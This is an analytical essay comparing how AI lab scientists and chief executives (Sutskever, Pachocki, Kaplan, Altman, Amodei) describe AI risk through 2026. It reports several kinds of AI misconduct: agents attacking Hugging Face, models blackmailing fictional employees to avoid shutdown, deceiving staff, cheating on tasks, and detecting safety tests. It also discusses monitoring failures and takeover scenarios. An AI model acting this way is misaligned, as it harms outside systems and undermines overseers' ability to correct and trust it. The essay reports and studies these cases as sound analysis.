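When Sutskever resigned, he posted that the company's trajectory had been "nothing short of miraculous" and that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman and his colleagues. This was much more reassuring than the July 2023 announcement, which did not guarantee success. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who had supervised Sutskever's doctorate, was harsher. He told Bloomberg, in remarks quoted by Fortune (2024), that people like Sutskever had wanted to spend significant resources on safety and people like Altman had not. Hinton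 may well have been right, but his account does not show that Sutskever himself spoke bluntly.

### The vote to remove Altman

In November 2023, Sutskever and three other directors voted to remove Altman. The board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever had just given an interview about rogue AI, so it was natural to connect the interview with the vote, and many people assume he had already delivered his real warning by then. Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk, who had helped persuade Sutskever to join OpenAI, wanted to know what had scared him so badly.

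The later evidence is mostly about honesty and management. It comes from Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the company's non-profit purpose. Lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025, and the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* contains much of his testimony.

Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had asked him for supporting material. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought the right response was "Termination". He did not send Altman a copy because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions about him "disappear". He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak.

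Much of Sutskever's evidence was second-hand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He wrote that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, based on her conversation with another executive, and he did not check it. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

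One part of the memo touches on safety. Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, had to go before the DSB, the board that reviewed models for safety before release. He alleged that Altman had misreported a colleague's opinion, but did not claim that the model was misaligned. By 2025 Sutskever did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had been for or against it.

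Sutskever's account of the days after the vote suggests that he was not secretly alarmed about a dangerous system. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Toner replied, in effect, that this could be consistent with OpenAI's mission. Lawyers asked Sutskever whether he had agreed. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which the answer would be yes, but at that point it was "definitely 'No'". Someone who believed OpenAI was about to lose control of a dangerous system would probably have answered differently.

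Sutskever quickly reversed course. *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) reported on 20 November that he "deeply regrets" his role and was threatening to quit unless the board resigned. According to Fortune (2026), he later testified that he had backed Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. Toner's testimony, in the same report, supports the governance reading. She said there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight.

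The deposition also suggests that Sutskever did not always favour speaking openly. Although he wrote 52 pages against Altman in private, he objected when Toner published an article criticising OpenAI in October 2023. He recalled that the article also praised Anthropic, and he thought this was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. At one point he supported removing her from the board.

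Sutskever came closest to linking Altman's conduct to AI safety when he testified in court on 11 May 2026. He agreed that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). AI News reports that his reason was that executives at OpenAI lacked correct information, which would harm any ambitious project. He was criticizing how Altman ran the company, though a listener could infer that its AI would be less safe as a result.

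The court was also a poor place to learn what Sutskever thinks about misaligned AI. The judge had warned the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", as ABC News reported. He gave other reasons for his vote, at length and under oath, but his silence about misaligned AI there doesn't rule out that fear of it influenced him.

### Sutskever as a chief executive

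Sutskever cofounded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and became its chief executive in 2025, after another cofounder had run it for the first year. His career offers a rough test of whether chief scientists speak bluntly because their job allows it. If so, he should have become more guarded once he had investors and a company of his own to protect.

Sutskever was guarded about his new company. Asked in the 2025 deposition why he had left OpenAI, he said he'd had "a big new vision" that suited a new company, which would do "a new and different kind of research". He declined to elaborate, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. By then investors had put more than $3 billion into the company and valued it at $32 billion. By contrast, at OpenAI in 2023 he had told outsiders what his team would try, in what order and by when.

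But a start-up has an ordinary reason to hide its methods from larger rivals, and keeping research secret is different from being vague about danger. In the same deposition, Sutskever was bleak about who would end up in charge of AGI. He expected it to be someone very good at power, described the choice as "a lot like choosing between different politicians", and thought a saint would find it very hard to get there. But he was talking about the people who might control AGI, himself potentially among them, and not about misaligned AI.

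His longest public discussion as a chief executive was in November 2025 with Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who had interviewed Legg. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) sets out the best-known part, his division of the field's history into an age of research until 2020, an age of scaling (making models and their training bigger) until 2025, and another age of research from 2026. He may be right, but the belief is also convenient for the head of a small laboratory, because a company that can't outspend OpenAI needs ideas to matter more than computers.

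He also discussed alignment with Patel, suggesting that people build AI that cares about sentient life in general. He said it would help to cap the power of the strongest systems, though he was not sure how to do it. He expected AI that learns as well as a person in roughly five to twenty years. His answers were substantive, and he was candid about his uncertainty over a cap, but they were less specific than the 2023 announcement, which had a research plan, a budget and a deadline that outsiders could check.

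Sutskever's 2026 testimony dealt with Altman and OpenAI's past, and lawyers chose the questions. He spoke frankly about his former colleague while he still owned a large stake in OpenAI, but this was not a chief executive's warning about AI.

As a chief executive, Sutskever became vaguer about his plans and more commercial, in that he now had to raise money. He did not clearly speak in public less often, because he had given few interviews as a chief scientist too. Unlike Altman, he did not tour the world as a chief executive, which suggests that some of the difference in how often the two men speak comes from temperament.

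The case can't settle much more than this, because too much changed at once. Sutskever moved from a company with a famous product to one that had told the public very little, the industry changed over two years, and the 2023 text that makes him look blunt had a co-author. Altman fits the same pattern, since his fullest explanation of how AI could kill everyone also dates from before he ran an AI company. His case adds some evidence, but for both men the earlier statement was a prepared text and the later ones were mostly answers to questions.

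## Does Jakub Pachocki speak more openly than Sam Altman today?

Pachocki's case allows a cleaner comparison than Sutskever's, because Pachocki wrote his bluntest text alone. OpenAI published *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) on its website on 6 September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face and days after it began releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra. Altman spoke about losing control of AI several times that autumn, so both men have recent statements to compare.

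### What Pachocki wrote

Pachocki began by saying that AI is "grown more than designed". Developers repeat one simple adjustment to a model a vast number of times, using enormous computing power. Researchers can find small mechanisms in the resulting system, much as neuroscientists can in a brain, but nobody fully understands how the whole thing works. He called OpenAI's large training runs experiments and admitted that the results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

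Pachocki argued that a mind made this way may not follow human principles by default, or extend them to new cases as a person would. He distinguished goal alignment from value alignment. Goal alignment is whether the AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given. Value alignment is whether it holds general principles and acts on them sensibly when its instructions are unclear or conflicting, or when somebody is trying to mislead it. An assistant that books exactly the flights its owner wants has good goal alignment, but its value alignment is poor if it would just as readily help a thief book flights on the owner's card. Pachocki accepted that the boundary can blur, but said he generally means value alignment when he talks about the long-term importance of alignment research.

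Value alignment is difficult because developers can train a model only in some situations and have to hope that its values carry over to the rest. A model might learn to be honest in short conversations with customers and then be assigned to run a month-long project alongside a hundred other AI systems. Pachocki wanted future systems to keep human values whether or not they believe anyone is supervising them. But he wrote that "we do not have a satisfactory theory of generalization", meaning how training carries over to new situations, and he doubted that researchers would find one soon without help from more powerful AI.

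He described how each of the two main training methods can fail:

- Reward-based training, which Legg and Sutskever also doubted, now usually has another AI as the judge. It works well in the average case but can break down in situations that the training did not cover. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people, yet did other things that clearly went against the spirit of what they had learned.
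- Developers can also build on the decent behaviour that a model picks up from the text it first learns from. But if they then train it hard enough to achieve very difficult goals, it may learn to bend its good-sounding thoughts until they justify whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki thought that another company's model had probably done this in recent security incidents.

He added that OpenAI could rely less and less on its main method of monitoring its models.

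In his starkest passage, Pachocki wrote that people may be used to thinking of AI as a tool, but "some agents will be pursuing their own objectives", and they will get people to work with them by bargaining, trickery or blackmail. His "will" was firmer than the 2023 statement by Sutskever and his co-author that superintelligence "could" lead to disaster, although he was predicting bad behaviour and not the end of humanity. He also expected misuse and misalignment to become harder to tell apart, because a very capable agent that a criminal has trained to do harm may go well beyond what the criminal intended.

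Pachocki concluded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He thought the safety frameworks that companies now write for themselves should become mandatory conditions for further development, and that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them.

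Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, found Pachocki's argument circular. Pachocki thought the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly was to build defences against other AI, which makes more powerful AI the answer to powerful AI. Yet he also wanted companies to slow down. The two positions can be compatible, since a company could build defences with the models it can vouch for and hold back the others. Pachocki warned against making defence "an excuse for recklessness", but he did not explain what a company should do if a rival's system is already dangerous and the only model able to stop it hasn't passed safety checks.

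### How the essay does on the five markers

The essay clearly meets the marker for a mechanism, because it explains how training might produce a system with the wrong values in more detail than either Legg or Sutskever did.

Pachocki's proposal also meets the marker for a costly request. Hassabis's July plan would stop a company from selling a model that failed its tests, while Pachocki's rules could stop it from developing the next model. However, rivals would face the same rules. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026) also notes that Pachocki did not announce an immediate slowdown or argue for stopping AI research outright. He defended OpenAI's decision to aim its research at recursive self-improvement, which he believed was the only way to remain at the frontier. He promised that OpenAI would unilaterally hold back further scaling "as needed",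 but OpenAI would decide when that was necessary.

Pachocki was milder than his predecessor about the worst outcome, since he did not mention human extinction or give a probability for it. He wrote about keeping "the future in humanity's hands" but did not describe what losing it would be like. He was also vague about timing, expecting further jumps in capability, at least as large as the recent ones, in "the next few years".

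Read strictly, "no lab" includes OpenAI, so he admitted that his own company lacks a solution. He had just used OpenAI's agents as an example of training that failed, which supports that reading. But he softened the admission by claiming that Astra was "significantly better aligned" than an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

In *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the essay probably the best account of the situation from inside a major lab, but he was bothered by this claim that Astra is better aligned. He thought it might be better aligned in some ways and not in others, and would have preferred a precise statement, such as how much less often it misbehaves in typical tasks. His complaint seems fair, because Pachocki had explained earlier in the essay that results become harder to interpret as systems become more capable, and this applies to evidence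 that a system is better aligned in general.

### Had Pachocki changed his mind?

He had sounded more confident six months earlier. In March 2026 he talked to MIT Technology Review about OpenAI's plan to automate research, and looked forward to having "a whole research lab in a data center". According to Arnett's (2026) summary of the interview, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, he acknowledged that such a system could go off the rails, misunderstand its instructions or be hacked. He considered monitoring the best defence then, but trusted it less by September.

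Earlier in 2026, Pachocki and Altman signed a public note on OpenAI's goals. According to TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, the note reaffirmed the company's commitment to AGI on condition that it benefits all of humanity. In the essay, Pachocki mentioned three priorities he had recently outlined with Altman, including faster scientific progress and a personal AGI for everyone. He wrote about the third, getting safely through the automation of AI research, which he thought was by far the most urgent.

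Pachocki's beliefs may have changed less than his tone. He recalled a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him and a colleague that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than people in their lifetimes. They spent that night at the office, wondering how to alert everyone. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who said there had been "no shortage of this attitude" for as long as they had worked there, but that the company had not shown it enough in its communications.

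Both accounts deserve some caution because they come from insiders looking back after alarm had become much more common in the industry. The evidence available to Pachocki had certainly changed. In March he told a journalist that a system could go off the rails, and by September his company's agents had attacked another business.

### What Altman was saying before the essay

In July 2025 an audience member at a Federal Reserve event in Washington asked Altman what kept him awake at night. The first of the three scenarios he listed was misuse, in which "the bad guy gets superintelligence first", according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI CEO reveals what it is about AI that keeps him awake*. The same week, he told the podcaster Theo Von that "no one knows what happens next". *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity* (Lichtenberg, 2025) summarised him as saying that the ethical alignment of AI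 was urgent and unresolved. If this summary is right, Altman conceded the main point of Pachocki's essay more than a year before Pachocki published it, though in passing and without explaining it.

In October 2025, Altman said on stage with the economist Tyler Cowen that he was more concerned that AI might sway people by accident than that it might deliberately take over, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). For a profile published in April 2026, The New Yorker asked him about the many safety researchers who had left OpenAI. "My vibes don't really fit with a lot of this traditional A ..." he said, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reports.

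So the spring of 2026 is when Pachocki looks franker than Altman. He told a magazine that the system he was building might go wrong, while Altman told another that he didn't fit in with the people who worry about such things. But the two magazines had asked about different subjects. Altman was explaining a quarrel with former colleagues, and he could dislike their manner and still share their fears.

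Altman's tone changed after the attack on Hugging Face, which he called the first safety incident he had felt viscerally. In late July he said on the podcast Invest Like the Best that developers might have to slow down to give society time to protect itself against new capabilities, according to OKDIARIO's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI (41 años)* (2026). He thought the hard part would be doing this without the labs appearing to collude or to turn regulation to their own advantage. Pachocki's call for slowdowns came more than a month later.

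Altman repeated the point in August. He told TIME that OpenAI had clearly made "some missteps", according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026). In Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, he explained why the company had delayed a major training run: "Getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum."

In the first week of September, Altman was both alarming and cheerful. On 2 September he told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". In a second interview with the same reporter, published the day after Pachocki's essay, he was enthusiastic that AI could now build businesses for people who have an idea but can't build it themselves. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* notes that the two statements don't exactly contradict each other.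 He also told Bloomberg TV that the industry had not done enough to communicate AI's potential benefits, according to a Bloomberg report that Insurance Journal ran as *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI*.

Altman was bound to sound less worried on average than Pachocki, because Altman gave three interviews in a week, partly to promote a new product, and Pachocki wrote a single essay about danger.

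### Two admissions that nobody has solved alignment

Pachocki and Altman sound most alike on whether any lab has solved alignment. Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep going at full speed for much longer. According to the Indian newspaper Mint, Altman told Fortune, "We have not solved alignment," and then, "I believe no lab has solved alignment."

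The remarks may be only five days apart, though they appear to be a month apart because Fortune's *Sam Altman* page dates its magazine feature on him to 5 October. Alyson Shontell, Fortune's editor-in-chief, interviewed Altman for an hour on 11 September. The next day she reported that he would have no problem standing up to his investors if he needed to pause or stop development (Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). Mint's October account of the Fortune interview includes a longer version of the same promise, so the feature probably draws on the September conversation. Altman may have made the remark about alignment then or in a later conversation.

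Pachocki came first on either date, and Altman had presumably read his chief scientist's essay. Altman may have repeated the line because he agreed with it or because OpenAI had adopted it as its position. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that they reached the same view independently.

Altman's wording is blunter in one respect, because "we" can only mean OpenAI and "have not solved" is unconditional. Pachocki's sentence, read literally, allows every lab to continue at full speed for a little while. But it also identifies something that labs will soon have to stop doing, whereas a company could agree with Altman's statement without changing what it does.

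Elsewhere in the interview, Altman said he would be happy to stand before his investors, tell them "I'm sorry" and make a decision "extremely against" their financial interest for the good of humanity. This is a striking promise for a chief executive to make, but it depends on such a decision becoming necessary, and Pachocki argued that this moment was close.

Pachocki and Altman differ more in their reassurances than in their admissions. Pachocki said Astra was better than an earlier model. Altman said Astra was not an existential threat, and that people could keep control of AI even as it approached superintelligence. He compared the present with the Industrial Revolution, when many people wanted to stop the machines, and said he "wouldn't go back" to the world before them.

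Altman can consistently say both that alignment is unsolved and that Astra poses no existential threat, provided Astra is too weak to destroy humanity whatever its values. But the reassurance then depends on knowing the limits of what Astra can do, and Pachocki had just written that it was becoming "increasingly difficult to understand exactly how capable" such systems are.

Altman also discussed a numerical probability, which Pachocki did not. That week a researcher had resigned from Anthropic and put the chance of AI killing everyone by 2030 at more than 10 per cent. Altman told Shontell that it would be unacceptable to take a 10 per cent chance of this happening by the end of the decade, and that OpenAI had not taken such a risk and would not. His answer implies that he puts the risk from OpenAI's own work below 10 per cent, but it does not give his estimate of the overall chance of extinction.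 A company that has not solved alignment would also have trouble proving that its risk is below 10 per cent.

The settings explain part of the contrast. Altman was answering a business journalist who also asked when OpenAI would go public, and his lack of caveats may owe as much to the interview as to his candour. Pachocki was writing an essay, which may explain his technical detail as much as his job does.

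Altman may have sacrificed little by ruling out a share sale in 2026. He said that going public would be "ill-advised" given everything happening with safety. But the New York Times had reported in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI was leaning towards waiting until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI will not go public this year* (2026). Safety may have strengthened the case for a delay that the company already favoured for other reasons.

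Altman made a more telling remark, which few chief executives preparing to sell shares would volunteer, about OpenAI's combination of a non-profit and a business. He called this structure incredibly complex, but said the company had put up with it for moments like this one, when it must be able to make decisions that don't obviously serve its shareholders (Exame's *Altman diz que IPO da OpenAI em 2026 seria “imprudente”* (2026)).

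### Altman on losing control

Amodei published his call for a slower pace on 12 September, and Altman replied in a series of posts on X two days later. "First, we could lose control of the future to AI," he wrote, and called this "unacceptable", according to The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way*. He also feared that one person or company might use an extraordinarily powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. He welcomed federal safety rules and said companies need not wait for legislation to start work. He added that by "slow" he did not mean "stop", OKDIARIO reports.

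In October, Altman named the same two dangers to Vanity Fair: a serious accident in which AI escapes control and society can't stop it, and the concentration of AI in too few hands. Spider's Web's *Szef OpenAI mówi o sobie jak o zbawcy ludzkości* (2026) reports that he acknowledged OpenAI had judged its next model, Astra 6.1, too risky to release as planned. On a podcast with Raj Shamani, he said people might "intentionally or accidentally" cede control of the future to far more capable systems, "and we can't get it back" (TechRadar's *We can't get it back*).

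Someone who fears only a loss of control might want a few careful specialists to keep the strongest models to themselves. Naming concentration of power as a second danger gives a reason against that. Altman had said in July that he was terrified of people using real fears about AI to justify such an arrangement. He may be right, and Pachocki also mentioned extreme concentration of power, in one sentence near the end of his essay. But the position is convenient for OpenAI, which says it has more than a billion active users.

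In November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave an interview together. Business Today reported that both strongly disagreed with the idea that people should gradually hand control to AI. Altman said it would be "very bad" if companies and the world treated the next four years as they had treated the last four. He also said, "I don't want to be a Labrador", meaning that people should keep making decisions and inventing things for themselves. The comparison applies even to AI that treats people well, because a Labrador can have a kind owner and a comfortable life.

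Altman and Brockman turned this into a proposal on 30 November, in a post on the company's blog titled "People must remain in control of the future". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) sets out its main points:

- There should be limits on how much smarter than people AI can become. The limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and as human abilities grew.
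- Developers should have to show that they have adequate safeguards before they pass each new threshold of capability.
- The most promising basis for the thresholds is perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, together with other tests. OpenAI would publish its own progress on this measure, although the information is commercially sensitive.
- OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future.

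Altman and Brockman's proposal goes further than Pachocki's essay in one respect. Pachocki's conditions concern whether developers can be confident that a system is safe, whereas Altman and Brockman wanted a limit even on a perfectly aligned system, since it too could slip beyond human control. The proposal would constrain OpenAI if governments or rival labs adopted it, but Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, and a high enough limit would not constrain OpenAI for years. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, and admitted that it was "not a natural position for me to be excited about".

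### Blunter, earlier or more technical?

| Marker | Pachocki, September essay | Altman, September to November |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Yes: training fails in new situations, or under pressure to achieve hard goals | In part: people cede control to far more capable systems |
| Worst outcome | In part: people might not keep control of the future | Yes: a loss of control that people can't reverse |
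| Number or date | In part: "the next few years" | In part: rejects a 10 per cent risk but gives no estimate |
| Own company lacks a solution | Yes, as one of several labs | Yes, in the first person |
| Costly request | Yes: mandatory conditions for further development | Yes: limits on how smart AI can become |

The table slightly favors Altman because his column draws on several interviews and posts, one of them written with Brockman, while Pachocki's draws on one essay. If we compared only statements from the first half of September, the November proposal would be excluded and Pachocki's request would be the more demanding one. Altman's description of the worst outcome would still be plainer, because he wrote on 14 September that people could lose control of the future to AI.

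Pachocki spoke more technically about misalignment than Altman did, explaining how an AI could come to have values that its makers did not intend. Altman mostly described people losing control, which could happen through misalignment, through carelessness or because they chose to hand it over. He made clear what he feared but did not explain why training might cause it.

Pachocki wrote a few days or weeks before Altman that no lab had solved alignment, but he was not consistently the first to speak openly. In July, Altman had already raised the possibility of slowing down, and OpenAI had published a similar admission about alignment under Sutskever's name in 2023. Both men became blunter after the same incident, and that incident probably explains more of the change in their language than their job titles do.

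## Is Jared Kaplan blunter than Dario Amodei at Anthropic?

In January 2026, six months before the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei published an essay warning the public about the dangers of AI. Kahn (2026) puts its length at 20,000 words in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. Kaplan has made his case more briefly, in a written statement to the US Senate in 2023 and in interviews since. Anthropic is therefore a difficult case for the view that chief scientists are blunter than chief executives.

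### Kaplan's statement to the Senate

Kaplan wrote his statement for a Senate forum on 6 December 2023 titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", but the text was calmer than the title. *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Kaplan, 2023) gave two "commonsense reasons" for concern. One was that it "may be tricky" to build safe and steerable systems once they are about as intelligent, and as aware of their surroundings, as their designers. The other was that rapid progress would disrupt jobs, economies and the balance of power. Kaplan wrote twice that the AI systems of the time were not an imminent concern.

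He did explain part of the difficulty, warning that people may not be able to judge a model's answers well enough to train it. He wanted AI systems to help with the supervision. Sutskever and his co-author had made both points five months earlier. He also told the senators that language models had already shown surprising behaviours, including self-preservation and deception. He suggested that researchers could deliberately train such traits into small, harmless models and measure how the traits change as models grow.

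Sutskever and his co-author admitted they had no solution, but Kaplan wrote that "it may turn out that creating safe AI systems is easy", and that it was crucial to prepare for less optimistic scenarios. He did not mention extinction or give a probability of disaster.

His most demanding passage was about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September, which set stricter safety rules for more dangerous models. Kaplan told the senators that the policy implicitly required Anthropic to pause training if its models advanced faster than its ability to follow those rules. He saw this as a strength because having to solve a safety problem before training the next model gives a company a commercial reason to solve it. He hoped other labs would adopt similar policies.

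### Letting AI train itself

Kaplan sounded more worried in the Guardian interview two years later. He called letting AI systems train themselves the "ultimate risk", and wondered whether people would lose control of the process and whether they would even know what the systems were doing. "Once no one's involved in the process, you don't really know," he said, as Landymore quotes him in *Anthropic’s Chief Scientist Says We’re Rapidly Approaching the Moment That Could Doom Us All*.

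He was also optimistic that developers could keep AI aligned with human interests. This was consistent with his fear, which was about a step the industry had not yet fully taken: letting AI systems design the next model without human checks. Methods that work while people check each new model might fail at that point. He also allowed that AI might stop improving, though he didn't expect it to.

In Landymore's account, Kaplan described the choice as humanity's and did not say what Anthropic would do if the rest of the world chose badly. This matters for the marker about costly requests because Anthropic is one of the few companies that could take the risk he described.

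### Amodei's January essay

Amodei wrote about the same danger in much more detail the following month. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asks the reader to imagine a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and working far faster than ordinary humans. These people represent the many copies of a future AI system. He first lists "autonomy risks", his name for the danger that the system has bad intentions of its own. He thinks such a country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, so the danger depends on whether it would make that choice.

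Amodei rejects the view that AI will only ever do what its developers train it to do, just as a robot vacuum cleaner would never try to kill someone. Developers have already seen deception, blackmail and cheating in models they trained to behave well, he replies. He also rejects the opposite view, that training will inevitably produce a system that seeks power because power is useful for almost any goal. He thinks this theory is tidy but unproven. It assumes that a model pursues one goal single-mindedly, whereas the models his company has studied seem to pick up many humanlike motives from the text they learn from.

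His own position lies between the two. Training is unpredictable, so models will develop some strange behaviours, and a few of these will be both persistent and destructive. He gives several examples of how this could go wrong in a very capable system:

- A model might absorb the many science-fiction stories in which AI rebels, and come to expect the same of itself.
- It might take a moral idea to an extreme, and decide that killing everyone is justified because people eat animals.
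- It might conclude that the world is a video game, which it wins by defeating all the other players.

Amodei acknowledges that these scenarios sound far-fetched, then describes what Anthropic's model, Claude, has done in tests. In one experiment, researchers trained Claude on material suggesting that Anthropic was evil, and it deceived and undermined the company's employees. In another, they told Claude it would be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees responsible. Models from the other major developers often did the same.

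A third case came from Anthropic's real training environments. Researchers told Claude not to cheat on tasks where cheating was possible. It cheated anyway and then began to misbehave in unrelated ways, as if it had taken on a bad person's character. The company fixed this by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, to help researchers find flaws in the tasks, so that cheating no longer implied a bad character.

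Some critics say that experiments like the first two entrap the model by giving it an obvious reason to behave badly. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that developers notice only afterwards. He also doubts that testing before release would catch every problem, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified some of Anthropic's safety checks as tests. When researchers altered another model's internals so that it no longer detected that it was being tested, it behaved worse.

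No other text by a chief executive in the four pairs, including Altman's 2015 posts, explains misalignment this fully. Amodei names several mechanisms, writes plainly about AI exterminating humanity, and reports embarrassing results about his company's product. But he also thinks "our odds are good" if people act decisively, and he considered it realistic for Anthropic to train Claude during 2026 to almost never go against the spirit of its written principles.

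### The warning against doomerism

Before listing these dangers, Amodei asked his readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that disaster is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of talking about AI risk. He thought sensational voices in 2023 and 2024 had provoked a political backlash by using the language of science fiction and demanding extreme measures without evidence to justify them. He preferred to start with modest laws that make companies disclose their safety practices, and to add stronger rules if stronger evidence appeared.

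Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who had reservations about Pachocki's essay, thought this was the worst part of Amodei's mostly good essay. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he accuses Amodei of caricaturing people who are more worried than he is and of "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly". As Mowshowitz reads it, Amodei concedes that AI might kill everyone but warns people not to take this too seriously or ask for anything too expensive.

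The criticism is fair about the effect on others, since a researcher who gives a high probability of extinction could easily feel dismissed by Amodei. It is less fair about Amodei's own language, which was not timid. His caution in January was mostly about policy. He said much more significant action might become necessary, but only with stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" than anyone had then.

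### Who defended the end of the pause?

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped the promise Kaplan had praised to the Senate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the old policy was to stop training an AI that reached a certain threshold unless Anthropic could be certain the AI would be safe. The new policy allows a more flexible response.

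Kaplan explained the decision to TIME, saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Futurism. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a longer version of the same argument from the new policy. Anthropic argues there that if a careful company pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced systems.

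This argument has some force, but Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when Kaplan presented the pause as a good incentive. A company could also use the argument to justify almost any risk as long as a rival was taking a bigger one.

Kaplan was candid about the reason, since he could have called the change a technical improvement and not mentioned competition. But he was explaining a retreat. He told TIME in 2026 why Anthropic no longer wanted a rule he had told the Senate about in 2023, which could cost the company a great deal. A member of Anthropic's board also defended the rewrite in writing, and Semafor reports that Amodei had recently expressed a similar concern about slowing down alone. Still, the chief scientist explained this unpopular business decision to TIME, a job people usually expect a chief executive to do.

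In an April interview with The Free Press, Kaplan described what Claude Mythos could do and told Fischer that Anthropic had not trained it to focus on hacking. He said the skill came from its general intelligence and its ability with software. This is a mild way of saying that developers do not fully choose what their models can do, although he was talking about the model's abilities and not its goals.

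### From modest laws to a slower pace

Amodei asked for more as the year went on. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June, he compared lawmakers to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that he now thought "serious AI autonomy risks" might soon arrive and wanted the government to be able to block dangerous systems. The same month, Semafor reported in *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*, one of his cofounders wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or briefly pausing AI development.

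Amodei went further on 12 September, two months after the Hugging Face attack, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, which he thought companies should pursue "very carefully, if at all". The other reason was the attack. He feared that a group of agents just as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months by infecting computers and controlling them together. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected it to grow as AI became more powerful.

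This gives a clear mechanism and a date for the harm itself, which Legg's forecasts do not. Amodei also did not treat the attack as OpenAI's problem alone, because similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, "including at Anthropic".

His plan had three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

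Amodei opposed a slowdown in 2023 because he thought researchers could do little with the extra time. He considered the models too weak, so that studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists what he wanted companies to do with that time, including more alignment work, better testing and studying how models work internally.

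The plan is consistent with the February rewrite, since in both cases Anthropic declined to slow down alone. Anthropic also gives up less under the plan than it seems to. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so by his own account Anthropic would slow down only if its rivals did too. Its unconditional promise was to let evaluators in, and Altman matched that within hours.

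Critics have also faulted Anthropic's behaviour. In November, a group claimed that the company was developing its AI twice as quickly as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Nathan Calvin compiled a list of complaints that included the February rewrite and a letter to Congress, which Anthropic later walked back. The letter attributed incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders to a "misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", which is much more reassuring than what Amodei wrote in September.

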